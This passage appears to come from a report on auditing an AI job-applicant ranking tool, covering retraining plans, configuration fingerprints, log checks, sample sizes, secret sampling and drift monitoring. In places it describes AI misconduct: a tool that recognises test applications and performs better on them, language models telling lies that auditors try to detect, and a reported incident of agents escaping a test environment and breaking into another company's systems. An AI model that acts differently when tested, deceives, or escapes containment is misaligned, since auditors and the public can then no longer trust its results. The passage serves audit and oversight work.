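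A good result on one dataset also didn't carry over to others. One training recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question answering, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. This is a problem for any plan to retrain on fresh data, since each quarter's job applications differ somewhat from the last. Two quarters of applications probably differ much less than question answering and dialogue do, but a company can't assume that the difference is harmless.

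Most of the models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the tasks were closely related, so the failure rates may not apply to the ranking tool. Failure rates also depend on the training method. One model failed in 21% of its runs under one recipe and 2% under another, which trained it for longer in smaller steps. The company can't simply look up its own rate. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models, and none reported how often training failed.

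If a company tests every version before release, a failed training run does little harm. Those tests remain the more important safeguard, but the failure rate helps the company decide whether the training procedure is worth using. If one run in five fails, the chance of at least one failure in four quarterly retrainings is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). At that rate, the company will often have to choose between keeping an old version and retraining until a new one passes.

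### A plan for the ranking tool

The software company, which retrains the tool through the vendor's fine-tuning service, might file the following plan with its initial assessment. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Change covered | Retraining once a quarter, for office jobs and applications in English |
| Changes not covered | New model from the vendor, new kinds of data, other jobs, new definition of a failure |
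| Training data | Judgements by recruiters who couldn't see the ranking |
| Trial of the procedure | 22 runs before the plan takes effect, all within the 2% limits |
| Locked test set | 2,000 random applications and 2,000 from the group that makes up 5% of applicants, all from the latest quarter |
| Access to the test set | Employer keeps the judgements; company submits one version and gets the result after the decision |
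| Pass mark overall | At most 29 failures in 2,000 |
| Pass mark for the group | At most 29 failures in 2,000 |
| Comparison | Current version and launch version run on the same applications |
| If the version fails | Record the result, keep the current version, use a new test set next time |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version within a day of the tenth failure in the first 400 rechecked cases, overall or in the group |

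The training data exclude recruiters' ordinary decisions so that the tool doesn't learn from its own rankings. The AI Act requires providers of learning systems to reduce this kind of feedback. After each release, the company can reuse the recruiters' work by adding the test set to the training data. Until then, it must keep every application from people in the test set out of training, including their applications for other vacancies.

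The pass mark is 29 failures in 2,000, stricter than the 40 that the 2% limit would allow, to leave a margin for luck. A version with a true failure rate of 2% would pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would pass about 98% of the time. The group needs as large a sample as everyone else because, with 1,000 applications, an equally strict pass mark would be 12 failures, and a version with a 1% rate would fail the test about one time in five. The group sends about 6,000 applications a quarter, which is enough to draw the sample from. At the earlier cost of €3 per application, the 4,000 judgements cost €12,000 a quarter.

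The comparison helps to explain a bad result. If the launch version also does worse than it used to, the applications have probably changed. If only the new version does worse, the retraining is the more likely cause.

The rollback rule uses 400 random cases from four weeks of the weekly recheck, plus another 100 cases a week that recruiters recheck from the group over the same period. A version with a true failure rate of 1% would trigger the overall rule less than 1% of the time, and one with a 4% rate would trigger it about 96% of the time. The rule would catch a rise to 2% only about 28% of the time, so it can't replace ordinary monitoring.

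Rollback doesn't help applicants whom the bad version has already ranked. FDA asks device makers whether they will run earlier patients' data through an updated model and report the new results. The employer could similarly rerank the affected applications for every vacancy still open.

### How a plan goes wrong

The most common temptation is probably to reuse the test set. Suppose a version doesn't pass because it has 34 failures. The developers look at those 34 applications, adjust the training and run the same test again. The next version may pass because they fixed those cases, even if its failure rate on new applicants is no better. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed test set is no longer independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't solve the problem by itself. They recommend basing release decisions on cases that played no part in choosing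 the version, or on a protocol that limits what developers learn from repeated tests.

Reusing the cases can mislead even if the developers never see them. If they train ten versions, each with a true rate of 2%, and submit them all, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%, compared with 4% for a single version. This assumes the results are independent; the chance is lower if the versions tend to miss the same people. An auditor can compare the number of versions trained with the number of results on file, and should ask about any missing results.

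A plan, like the first assessment, can cover more than its evidence supports. Suppose the company widens its plan to five kinds of job in three languages, or 15 combinations, but keeps the overall sample at 2,000. Each combination then gets about 133 applications. Even with no failures among them, the true failure rate could be slightly above 2%. A full sample of 2,000 for each combination would cost €90,000 a quarter, before any extra checks on the group.

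The plan should also exclude the vendor's next model. All 22 trial runs used the current model, so they provide little evidence of how often the procedure would fail with another.

An average failure rate can hide one bad version, just as it can hide poor results for one group. If the plan limits only the average over four quarters, three versions at 1% and one at 4.5% would pass, with an average of just under 1.9%. But the version at 4.5% would cause 1,800 failures a month for three months, more than twice the agreed limit. Choi and colleagues suggest that a recipe card can set a separate threshold for each group and count a run as failed if it misses any of them. The ranking tool's plan applies the same rule to each version.

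## What evidence an auditor needs

An auditor who examines the ranking tool a year after launch relies mainly on records that the software company, the vendor and the employer kept. All three would prefer the audit to go well, so the auditor has to check that the records are complete and unaltered.

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which configuration is running? | Fingerprint and list of parts | Software company; vendor for the model | Compute the fingerprint again from the live system |
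| What was it assessed for? | Purpose statement, thresholds, test reports, declaration | Software company | Compare with the copy the employer received at the time |
| What did it do? | Logs, rechecked samples, incidents, complaints | Software company and employer | Match the log entries to the applications received |
| What did people do with its output? | Recruiters' searches, overrides and choices for interview | Employer | Compare the records with what recruiters say and do |
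| What changed? | Change records linked to versions | All three | Look for versions in the logs that no change record explains |

### Fingerprinting the configuration

A fingerprint, also called a hash or digest, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. The software company can fingerprint each part of the tool (prompts, settings, extraction program, filters, lists of qualifications), put the results in a list and then fingerprint the list. If the final string matches the baseline, no listed part has changed, and if it doesn't, the list shows which part did.

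The tool's memory changes whenever a recruiter leaves feedback, so it needs its own fingerprint and a saved daily copy. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so the company can fingerprint only the name and version number the vendor reports. If the vendor altered the model without changing either, the fingerprint would stay the same.

The vendor could close this gap by signing a fingerprint of the model file itself. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has auditors check that model makers sign their files and validate them before release. Without a signed file, an auditor has to compare the behaviour of the audited model with that of the model in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, suggests statistical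 signatures that can confirm whether the two are the same.

The auditor should compute the fingerprint from the live servers, because a company could register one configuration and run another. John deVadoss's *Conformance as a Distribution* suggests that the hosting platform run this check. Each log entry should also include the fingerprint, so the auditor can tell which configuration ranked an applicant in March as well as which one is running today.

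The same technique protects the assessment file. If the employer fingerprints the purpose statement, thresholds and test reports on the day the company signs its declaration, the company can't later change a threshold unnoticed. The auditor can then compare the purpose statement with the employer's list of vacancies and look for warehouse jobs.

### Checking the logs

The AI Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a hiring tool largely decides what to record.

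Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers. If logs are kept only for that minimum, an auditor who comes once a year could find half the year's logs deleted, which is a good reason for the 12-month retention period in the ranking tool's design record.

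To check whether the tool's log is complete, the auditor needs a count of applications from another source. Suppose the employer's recruitment system received 40,000 applications in March, but the log has 39,400 entries. The missing 600 may be files that the extraction program couldn't open. If a quarter of those applicants were qualified and nobody ranked them, the log leaves out 150 failures.

To reveal later edits, the company can include each day's log fingerprint in the next day's log and send the latest one to the employer every evening. Anyone who changed an entry from March would have to change every fingerprint since then to hide the edit, and the new fingerprints wouldn't match the employer's copies. This method can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. To check for false entries, the auditor can, with the employer's agreement, submit a few applications with known contents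 and see whether the log records them correctly.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor guide to how often a system fails. When an AI tool ranks applicants, for example, those who are rejected rarely know where it ranked them, so a month with 400 failures may produce no complaints.

Incident counts can also mislead if they leave out the fallback. Suppose the tool's failure rate rises to 3%, and the employer switches it off and has recruiters read every application, with a failure rate of 1%. The tool's own failures drop to zero, but the recruiters spend 2,000 hours a month to prevent 800 failures. At €30 an hour, that costs €60,000, or €75 per failure prevented, which may well be worth paying. *Conformance as a Distribution* shows that, on a measure based only on failures, switching off would score better at any price, as long as the fallback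 fails less often. The auditor therefore needs records of how often the fallback ran and what it cost.

Most of the evidence about recruiters comes from the employer. Under the design, recruiters are supposed to search below the cut-off for every vacancy, so the auditor can pick 30 vacancies and check whether a search was recorded for each. But a recorded search may have lasted only four seconds. Sitting with a few recruiters during a busy week would show whether they read the applications.

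### Tracing changes in both directions

An auditor who starts with the change records can find out whether someone approved and tested each recorded change. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, the auditor collects the full list of releases from several systems, checks it against the change records, and picks a sample that includes minor and emergency releases. The auditor then traces each sampled change from its approval to the exact versions of code and data, the comparison with the previous version, and the release.

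That method can miss changes that nobody recorded, so the auditor should also work backwards from the decision logs to the change records. If the logs contain 14 different fingerprints over six months and the change records account for only 12, two of the configurations that ranked applicants were never recorded. The auditor can then find out when those two ran and how many applications they handled.

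The guidelines also recommend testing the alarms, for example by introducing an artificial deviation. For the ranking tool, the auditor could have the company alter one setting in a test copy and see whether anyone receives an alert. The vendor and the employer need change records too.

### What different kinds of access allow

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access (queries only), white-box access (queries and the model's internals) and "outside-the-box" access (code, documents, data and internal test results). An auditor of the ranking tool should also interview staff.

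*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what an investigator can obtain, because the same party may get different access in different cases. Its typical example of grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box, is a business that deploys someone else's model. The employer fits this description because it has access to its own logs and recruiters, but not to the inside of the model.

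Using queries alone, an auditor can estimate how often the tool fails on a set of applications, or alter one detail, such as a graduation year, to see whether the ranking changes. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query limits may leave an evaluator with too little data for a reliable result. At 50 queries a day, a test on 1,000 applications would take 20 days.

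Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each extra resource helps an auditor. They trained programs to carry out three audit tasks and varied each program's size, how much of the target model it could access and how many queries it could make.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, using 1,650 small models trained for the purpose. For all but the smaller audit programs, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between groups is in the model's outputs.

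The second task was to detect cheating, where a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers improved detection, and with that access, making more queries also helped.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The score was the chance that a program would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.50. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the programs averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. The advantage didn't carry over well to kinds of lie the programs hadn't trained on, where even programs with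 full access averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on familiar lies.

The first two tasks used small artificial models, so the exact trade-offs probably won't hold for a hiring tool, but the general pattern is still useful. An auditor who wants the ranking tool's failure rate should ask for more cases before asking for the model's internals. Seeing the internals may not explain much, since Punzi and colleagues point out that even open-source models are hard to interpret. Queries alone won't establish whether the company shows auditors a better version than it gives applicants.

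An auditor can learn things from documents and staff that no test of the model can show, such as whether the company retested the model after each edit and who approved the last edit. But a policy may describe what managers want to happen rather than what staff do, so the auditor should ask several people how they made a particular decision and compare their answers with the record.

An investigation of a serious incident in 2026 shows how limited access can weaken investigators' conclusions. Goyal and colleagues recount that autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public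 information from their report.

An auditor hired by the employer has only the access that the contracts provide, but EU regulators have stronger rights. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and data sets where they need it for their work. They can demand the source code if they need it to judge conformity and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Under *Annex VII*, a notified body can also enter the premises where the provider designs and tests the system.

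### Grades of assurance

A three-week audit and a two-year audit can both end in "no problems found." Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly queries, some documents and interviews | Obvious dangers and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
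| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
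| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they judged that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon. They say the costs are very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more auditing, although many audit proposals come from people in that position.

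The levels don't fit the ranking tool well, because even the lowest cost estimate for level 1 is more than the €170,000 that the Commission assumed an average high-risk system was worth. But an auditor can apply the same principle at much lower cost by stating what they checked and what they took on trust. For example, they might report that they judged 1,000 real applications from March, confirmed the fingerprint on the company's servers, and relied on the vendor's word for the model version.

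If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against it, as financial auditors do. In the ranking tool's report, the auditor could mark a requirement as "not shown" if the company wouldn't provide the logs. Otherwise, a company whose logs showed problems would do better by withholding them.

### How many applications to check

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applications at random, has recruiters judge them, and finds 12 failures. The observed rate is 1.2%, but the true rate could be higher, because the sample may by chance contain disproportionately few failures. The auditor needs an upper bound, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with the result.

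The exact binomial method finds this bound by asking how bad the tool could be and still do this well by luck. For *k* failures in *n* cases, the bound *U* is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is just 5%:

C(*n*, 0)(1 − *U*)ⁿ + C(*n*, 1)*U*(1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *k*)*U*ᵏ(1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. If the true rate is *U* or higher, a result this good happens at most one time in 20, which is what the auditor's 95% confidence means. The method is "exact" because it uses these probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve.

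With 12 failures in 1,000, the bound is about 1.9% and the tool meets the 2% limit, but with 13 the bound is just over 2% and it doesn't. Equivalently, a tool with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would have 12 or fewer failures about 3.8% of the time and 13 or fewer about 6.4% of the time.

A good tool can also have bad luck. If the true rate is 1%, the tool passes this test only about 79% of the time. A larger sample makes the test fairer to good tools without making it easier for bad ones:

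| Applications judged | Most failures allowed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 1% passes | Cost at €3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | €447 |
| 500 | 4 | 44% | €1,500 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | €3,000 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | €6,000 |

The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on how many applications the employer receives. A sample of 1,000 is about as informative for 400,000 applications as for 40,000, provided the auditor draws it at random.

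The weekly recheck of 100 cases takes ten weeks to produce 1,000. The auditor can combine those weeks only if the same configuration ran throughout. If the company changed the prompt after week five, the auditor has two samples of 500, and a tool with a true rate of 1% has only a 44% chance of passing on either one. The auditor can use the fingerprints in the log to identify which cases ran under the same configuration.

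The calculation also assumes that the recruiters judge correctly. If they wrongly count 1% of the non-failures as failures, a true failure rate of 1% appears to be about 2%, and the tool passes only about 4% of the time. A second recruiter should therefore judge at least some of the cases independently.

The formula also works for checks on people. If an auditor samples 30 vacancies and finds that recruiters searched properly below the cut-off for every one, they may still have skipped that search for up to 9.5% of all vacancies.

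### The price of a guarantee for a small group

A random sample of 1,000 applications contains about 50 from the group that makes up 5% of applicants. When there are no failures, the formula reduces to *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 50 cases this gives 5.8%, so the group's true rate could be nearly three times the 2% limit even if the auditor found no failures. Showing that the rate is below the limit takes at least 149 cases from the group.

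If the group is to have the same guarantee as everyone else, with the same 79% chance that a good tool passes, the auditor needs 1,000 cases from the group. There are two ways to get them:

- *Enlarge the random sample.* The auditor would need about 20,000 applications (1,000 ÷ 0.05), which would cost €60,000.
- *Sample the group directly.* The auditor draws 1,000 of the 2,000 applications the group sends in a month. This costs €3,000 on top of the €3,000 for the overall sample.

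Waiting for the weekly recheck isn't realistic, because it would take nearly four years to reach 1,000 cases from the group.

*Conformance as a Distribution* shows that an overall audit can miss a high failure rate in a small group. In one of its examples, the limit on the failure rate is 5%, but a group that makes up 1% of cases fails 15% of the time. An overall audit of 400 cases still passes the system 85% of the time. Random sampling would require 31,200 cases to provide a guarantee for that group.

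The required sample size also rises with the number of groups, because each extra test is another chance to pass a bad result by luck. To keep the total risk at 5% across ten groups, the auditor can allow 0.5% for each, which raises the smallest possible sample from 149 to 263 per group. The auditor must also choose the groups before seeing the results, since anyone who searches enough groups afterwards can find some that look fine.

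### When the provider chooses the mix of cases

An assessment before launch often can't use real traffic, so the assessor tests the system on a mix of cases that the provider declares. Without falsifying any results, a provider can make the system look better by declaring a mix that favors it.

Suppose a later version of the ranking tool has a failure rate of 0.5% for clerical jobs and 4% for specialist jobs, and the employer receives equal numbers of applications for each. The true rate is 2.25%, and the tool would pass a fair test on 1,000 applications only about 1% of the time. If the company declares that 90% of applications are for clerical jobs, a test sample drawn to match has an expected failure rate of 0.85%, and the tool passes about 91% of the time.

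*Conformance as a Distribution* proposes a penalty based on the actual mix of jobs, which someone can count once the system is in use. For each real application, the regulator subtracts the declared share of each of the two kinds of job from 1 if that kind arrived and from 0 if it did not, then squares the differences and adds them. When the true mix is half and half, an honest declaration scores 0.5 on average, and a declaration of 90% clerical scores 0.82. The provider pays its average score times a set amount, so this misstatement costs it an extra 0.32 times that amount.

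If the set amount is three times what passing is worth to the company, declaring 90% costs the company 0.96 of that worth and raises its chance of passing by about 0.90, so it loses slightly. Declaring 80% costs 0.54 and raises the chance by about 0.56, so the company gains slightly. The paper proves that some small misstatement usually benefits the company at any finite penalty, because the gain from a small misstatement grows in proportion to its size while the cost grows with the square of its size.

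The penalty still limits the harm. The difference between the true failure rate and the rate under the declared mix is at most ½(*p*max − *p*min)√(*CV*/*λ*), where *p*max and *p*min are the failure rates for the worst and best kinds of use, *C* is the number of kinds, *V* is what passing is worth and *λ* is the set amount. In the example, the limit is about 1.4 percentage points when *λ* is three times *V*. Quadrupling the penalty halves the limit.

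The paper simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of use. With no penalty, only 2.4% of the simulated deployers declared their true mix of uses, and systems above the failure limit passed 46% of the time. With the penalty *λ* at ten times *V*, such systems passed 0.2% of the time, the same rate as under honest declarations.

Such a penalty works only if an outsider can see the real mix of vacancies. The employer can count its own vacancies, so it could write the penalty into its contract. The contract would need an exception for changes the employer made itself, such as a sudden drive to hire specialists.

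### A secret sample of real applications

Fairly chosen test cases don't help if the system can recognise them and behaves better when it does. Suppose the ranking tool's true failure rate is 2.5%, but it recognises every test application (perhaps because the dates are old) and fails 60% less often on them. The auditor then measures a failure rate of about 1%, and the tool passes 79% of the time. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number.

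*Conformance as a Distribution* describes a way round this:

1. Before the month begins, the auditor secretly chooses which incoming applications to check, such as the 17th, the 52nd and so on, up to 1,000 in all.
2. The auditor publishes a fingerprint of the list, mixed with a random secret so that nobody can work out the list from it.
3. The tool ranks all 40,000 applications as usual.
4. After the tool has ranked them, independent recruiters judge the chosen applications.
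5. The auditor reveals the list and the secret, and anyone can check them against the published fingerprint.

Nothing about an application shows that the auditor chose it, so the tool can't treat the sample differently. The auditor can't swap awkward cases for easier ones afterwards, because the list would no longer match. In the example, the tool would now pass only about 0.3% of the time. The sample also comes from the real mix of jobs, so a false declaration wouldn't affect it.

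Recruiters judge the sample only after applicants have been through the tool, so this method can't replace testing before launch. The company mustn't control the judging, and the recruiters mustn't enter their judgements in the tool's memory while the sample is still running. The sample also provides a check on the original assessor. If the assessor reported 1% and the secret sample shows 2.5%, someone should investigate the difference.

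In the paper's calculation, the limit is 5% and the true rate is 6%. A system that recognises every test passes 74% of the time on ordinary tests and 0.2% on a secret sample.

The paper's results are all theoretical or simulated, with no tests on language models or systems in use, and the simulations leave out judges' errors. The reasoning behind the secret sample is sound if its conditions hold, but the paper provides no evidence about how often providers misstate the mix or how well systems recognise tests.

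### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies have real reasons to resist auditors. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even query access to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data. Brundage and colleagues collect arrangements that other industries use for similar problems:

- The auditor reads sensitive files on the company's premises or on a monitored device.
- A "clean team" sees the secrets but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse them.
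- Different auditors see different parts of the system.
- The contract makes auditors liable for leaks.
- The public gets a summary, while the board and sometimes the regulator get the full report.

Software such as OpenMined's PySyft can also let two parties run a test without showing each other their confidential information. PySyft has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

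For the ranking tool, the auditor could inspect the prompts at the company's office and record only their fingerprints. The company shouldn't see the test applications.

Confidentiality becomes a problem when it lets the company control the findings, as OpenAI's right to redact did. A contract can instead let the company propose redactions and have an independent person decide on them. It can also forbid redacting the failure rate, the sample size or the list of things the auditor wasn't allowed to see.

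Personal data are harder to handle, because applicants never agreed to have an auditor read their work histories. Much of the judging can stay inside the employer's own system, where recruiters judge the applications with names removed and the auditor judges a small part of the sample again on site. For checks on recruiters, the auditor can usually work with results by vacancy instead of by named employee.

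To sample a group directly, someone has to know who belongs to it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment to the AI Act, includes a new Article 4a that lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias. They may do so only if strictly necessary and if other data wouldn't work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Other parties may not receive or access the data, which appears to rule out giving an outside auditor a file of applicants' ethnic origins.

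The employer can draw the sample itself, using random numbers that the auditor supplies, and report only the number of cases and failures in the group. The auditor can provide the program that draws the sample and watch it run, without seeing the data, to check that the employer didn't leave out awkward cases. Age and sex aren't legally sensitive categories, so Article 4a's ban on sharing doesn't apply to them, although ordinary data protection law does.

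## Detecting drift in data and outcomes

An audit describes the ranking tool during the month the auditor sampled. Between audits, the tool's results can get worse even if nobody changes it, because applicants, jobs and recruiters' standards change. The software company can watch for this drift by comparing recent applications with older ones, which takes little time or effort but may reveal little about failures. It can also have people check whether the tool was right, which takes longer and uses recruiters' time.

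### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* stand for an application and *y* for the correct answer, which here is whether the applicant is qualified. *P*(*x*) describes how common each kind of application is, and *P*(*y*) is the share of applicants who are qualified. *P*(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a person with a given application is qualified. Any of the three can change. The last column follows *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026).

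| What changes | Usual name | Example | Visible without the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*(*x*) | Covariate drift | More applicants write with AI | Yes |
| *P*(*y*) | Prior probability shift | A rival employer closes, and more qualified people apply | Partly |
| *P*(*y*\|*x*) | Concept drift | The employer starts to accept a vocational certificate in place of a degree | No |

In the last example, the applications look the same as before. The tool keeps marking down people without degrees, and only someone who judges applications by the new rule will notice. In practice, *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*|*x*) often change together. When applicants start writing with AI, *P*(*x*) changes, but good prose also becomes weaker evidence that the applicant can write, which changes *P*(*y*|*x*).

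A change in *P*(*y*) is easy to mistake for a fault in the tool. Suppose a tenth of applicants are qualified and the tool misses one in ten of them, so the failure rate is the usual 1%. If the qualified share doubles and the tool still misses one in ten, the failure rate reaches the 2% limit. The employer still has to do something about the 800 qualified people the tool now misses each month, but retraining may not help. A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a study in which researchers confused a change in patients' images with a change in how common the disease was, and adjusting the model for the wrong one made its probabilities less accurate.

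### The Population Stability Index

Banks have long monitored *P*(*x*) for their credit scorecards, because they may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaults. The usual measure is the Population Stability Index (PSI). An analyst sorts people into bins and compares each bin's share at the start, *q*, with its share now, *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a simulated example with four bins, based on how many credit cards applicants hold with other banks:

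| Cards elsewhere | Share at start | Share now | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| One | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
| Two | 15% | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three or more | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PSI is the total, about 0.20. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small or moderate change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. Some companies set their alert threshold at 0.2.

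These thresholds don't account for sample size. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) explains how to correct for it. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by *nm*/(*n* + *m*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins, where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. Suppose the software company compares 100 recent applications with 40,000 old ones, using ten bins. The PSI will then exceed 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time. With 40,000 applications on each side and four bins, the PSI would rarely exceed 0.0004 by chance, so a statistically significant change could still be far too small to matter.

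In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from unchanged data. With the alarm threshold set at 0.2 and 100 cases a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on an average of 29 of the 30 days. With 200 cases a day it did so on 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. Chance can also hide a real shift. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), repeated simulations of the same shift produced an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples fell below that threshold.

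If a bin was empty at the start and has one person in it now, the PSI is infinite because the formula divides by zero. An employer that started taking applications from a new job board would get this result on the first day. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without an alarm

In the credit card example, a PSI of 0.20 is high enough to warrant attention, but the average predicted risk of default barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%. Another characteristic had also changed, in the opposite direction. In a second simulation, du Pisanie and colleagues shifted six characteristics by about five percentage points each, mostly towards higher risk. The average predicted risk rose to 10.67%, but the PSI for each characteristic stayed below 0.03.

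Concept drift can make a model less accurate even when the inputs don't change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between how much a condition interfered with a person's work and whether they had treatment. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell substantially. Two standard tests that compared the distribution before and after detected no shift.

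Solozobov tested the same weakness on 590,540 online card transactions. A set of monitors that didn't use the fraud labels detected changes in the inputs in every period, whether or not the labels also changed. When only the labels changed, the monitors detected nothing, because they received the same data as before. More sensitive monitors of the same kind would also have missed the change.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether input alarms predict harm. It tested 15 existing detectors on two models and 14 datasets with known shifts, using batches of 128 cases. Seven of the shifts cut accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven did little or no harm. A detector called D-MMD caught the harmful shifts between 68% and 100% of the time, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless ones.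 In one dataset the shift made the model 9.4 points more accurate, and 12 of the 15 detectors still raised an alarm every time.

Nguyen and colleagues' own detector, which briefly retrains part of the model and measures how it responds, struck a better balance. But it too nearly always raised a false alarm on two of the harmless shifts. They also tuned one of its settings for each dataset using known shifted data, which a company wouldn't have in advance. They argue that no monitor of this kind can be perfect, because accuracy depends only on the cases the model gets wrong, while the monitor reacts to changes anywhere in the data.

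Two smaller studies also support caution about input alarms. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud model through several periods in which the inputs shifted and found no statistically significant drop in performance. *CredWise* (2026) found that the PSI for one measure of borrowers' credit use rose from 0.10 to 0.33 in a year, but did not conclude from this that the model had got worse.

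An input alarm is therefore a reason to check more cases, but not by itself a reason to retrain the tool or switch it off. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the employer might change its rules without any visible change in the applications.

### How many cases it takes to notice

The weekly recheck of 100 random applications measures failures directly. Suppose the true failure rate jumps from 1% to 3%. The simplest test waits for a fixed number of cases and raises an alarm if they contain too many failures. It is one-sided because only a rise matters. If it may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and should detect the rise 80% of the time, the number of cases it needs is approximately:

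*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

With *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 3%, this gives about 240 cases. The exact number is about 260, with an alarm at six failures, because failures come in whole numbers. At 100 cases a week, 240 cases take nearly two and a half weeks. In that time, the tool processes about 22,000 applications and wrongly ranks qualified people below the cut-off about 440 more times than it would have at the old rate.

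Smaller rises take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise to 2% takes about 790 cases, or eight weeks. Detecting a rise to 1.5%, the level at which the software company and the employer agreed to investigate, takes about 2,800 cases, or more than six months. The agreed level is still useful, but the weekly recheck can't quickly detect a rise to it.

The recheck covers about five cases a week from the group that makes up 5% of applicants, so collecting 240 of the group's cases takes 48 weeks. If the failure rate rises to 3% in this group alone, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, and about 440 more people in the group would wrongly miss the shortlist during those 48 weeks.

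These figures are for a count that starts on the day the rate changes. In practice nobody knows that day, so the company has to keep monitoring the rate.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

If the company runs a separate test with a 5% false alarm rate every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A weekly test of 100 cases can't have a rate of exactly 5%, because failures come in whole numbers. An alarm at three failures would have a false alarm rate of 7.9%, so to stay under 5% the company has to set it at four, which has a rate of 1.8%. The chance of a false alarm within a year is still 62%.

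Checking many measures, like checking many times, raises the chance of a false alarm. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes an automated system that retrained a medical imaging model whenever any of several measures fell by more than 5%. The system retrained eight of 18 models. For six of the eight, the "new" images were a random part of the original dataset, so no change over time could explain the fall.

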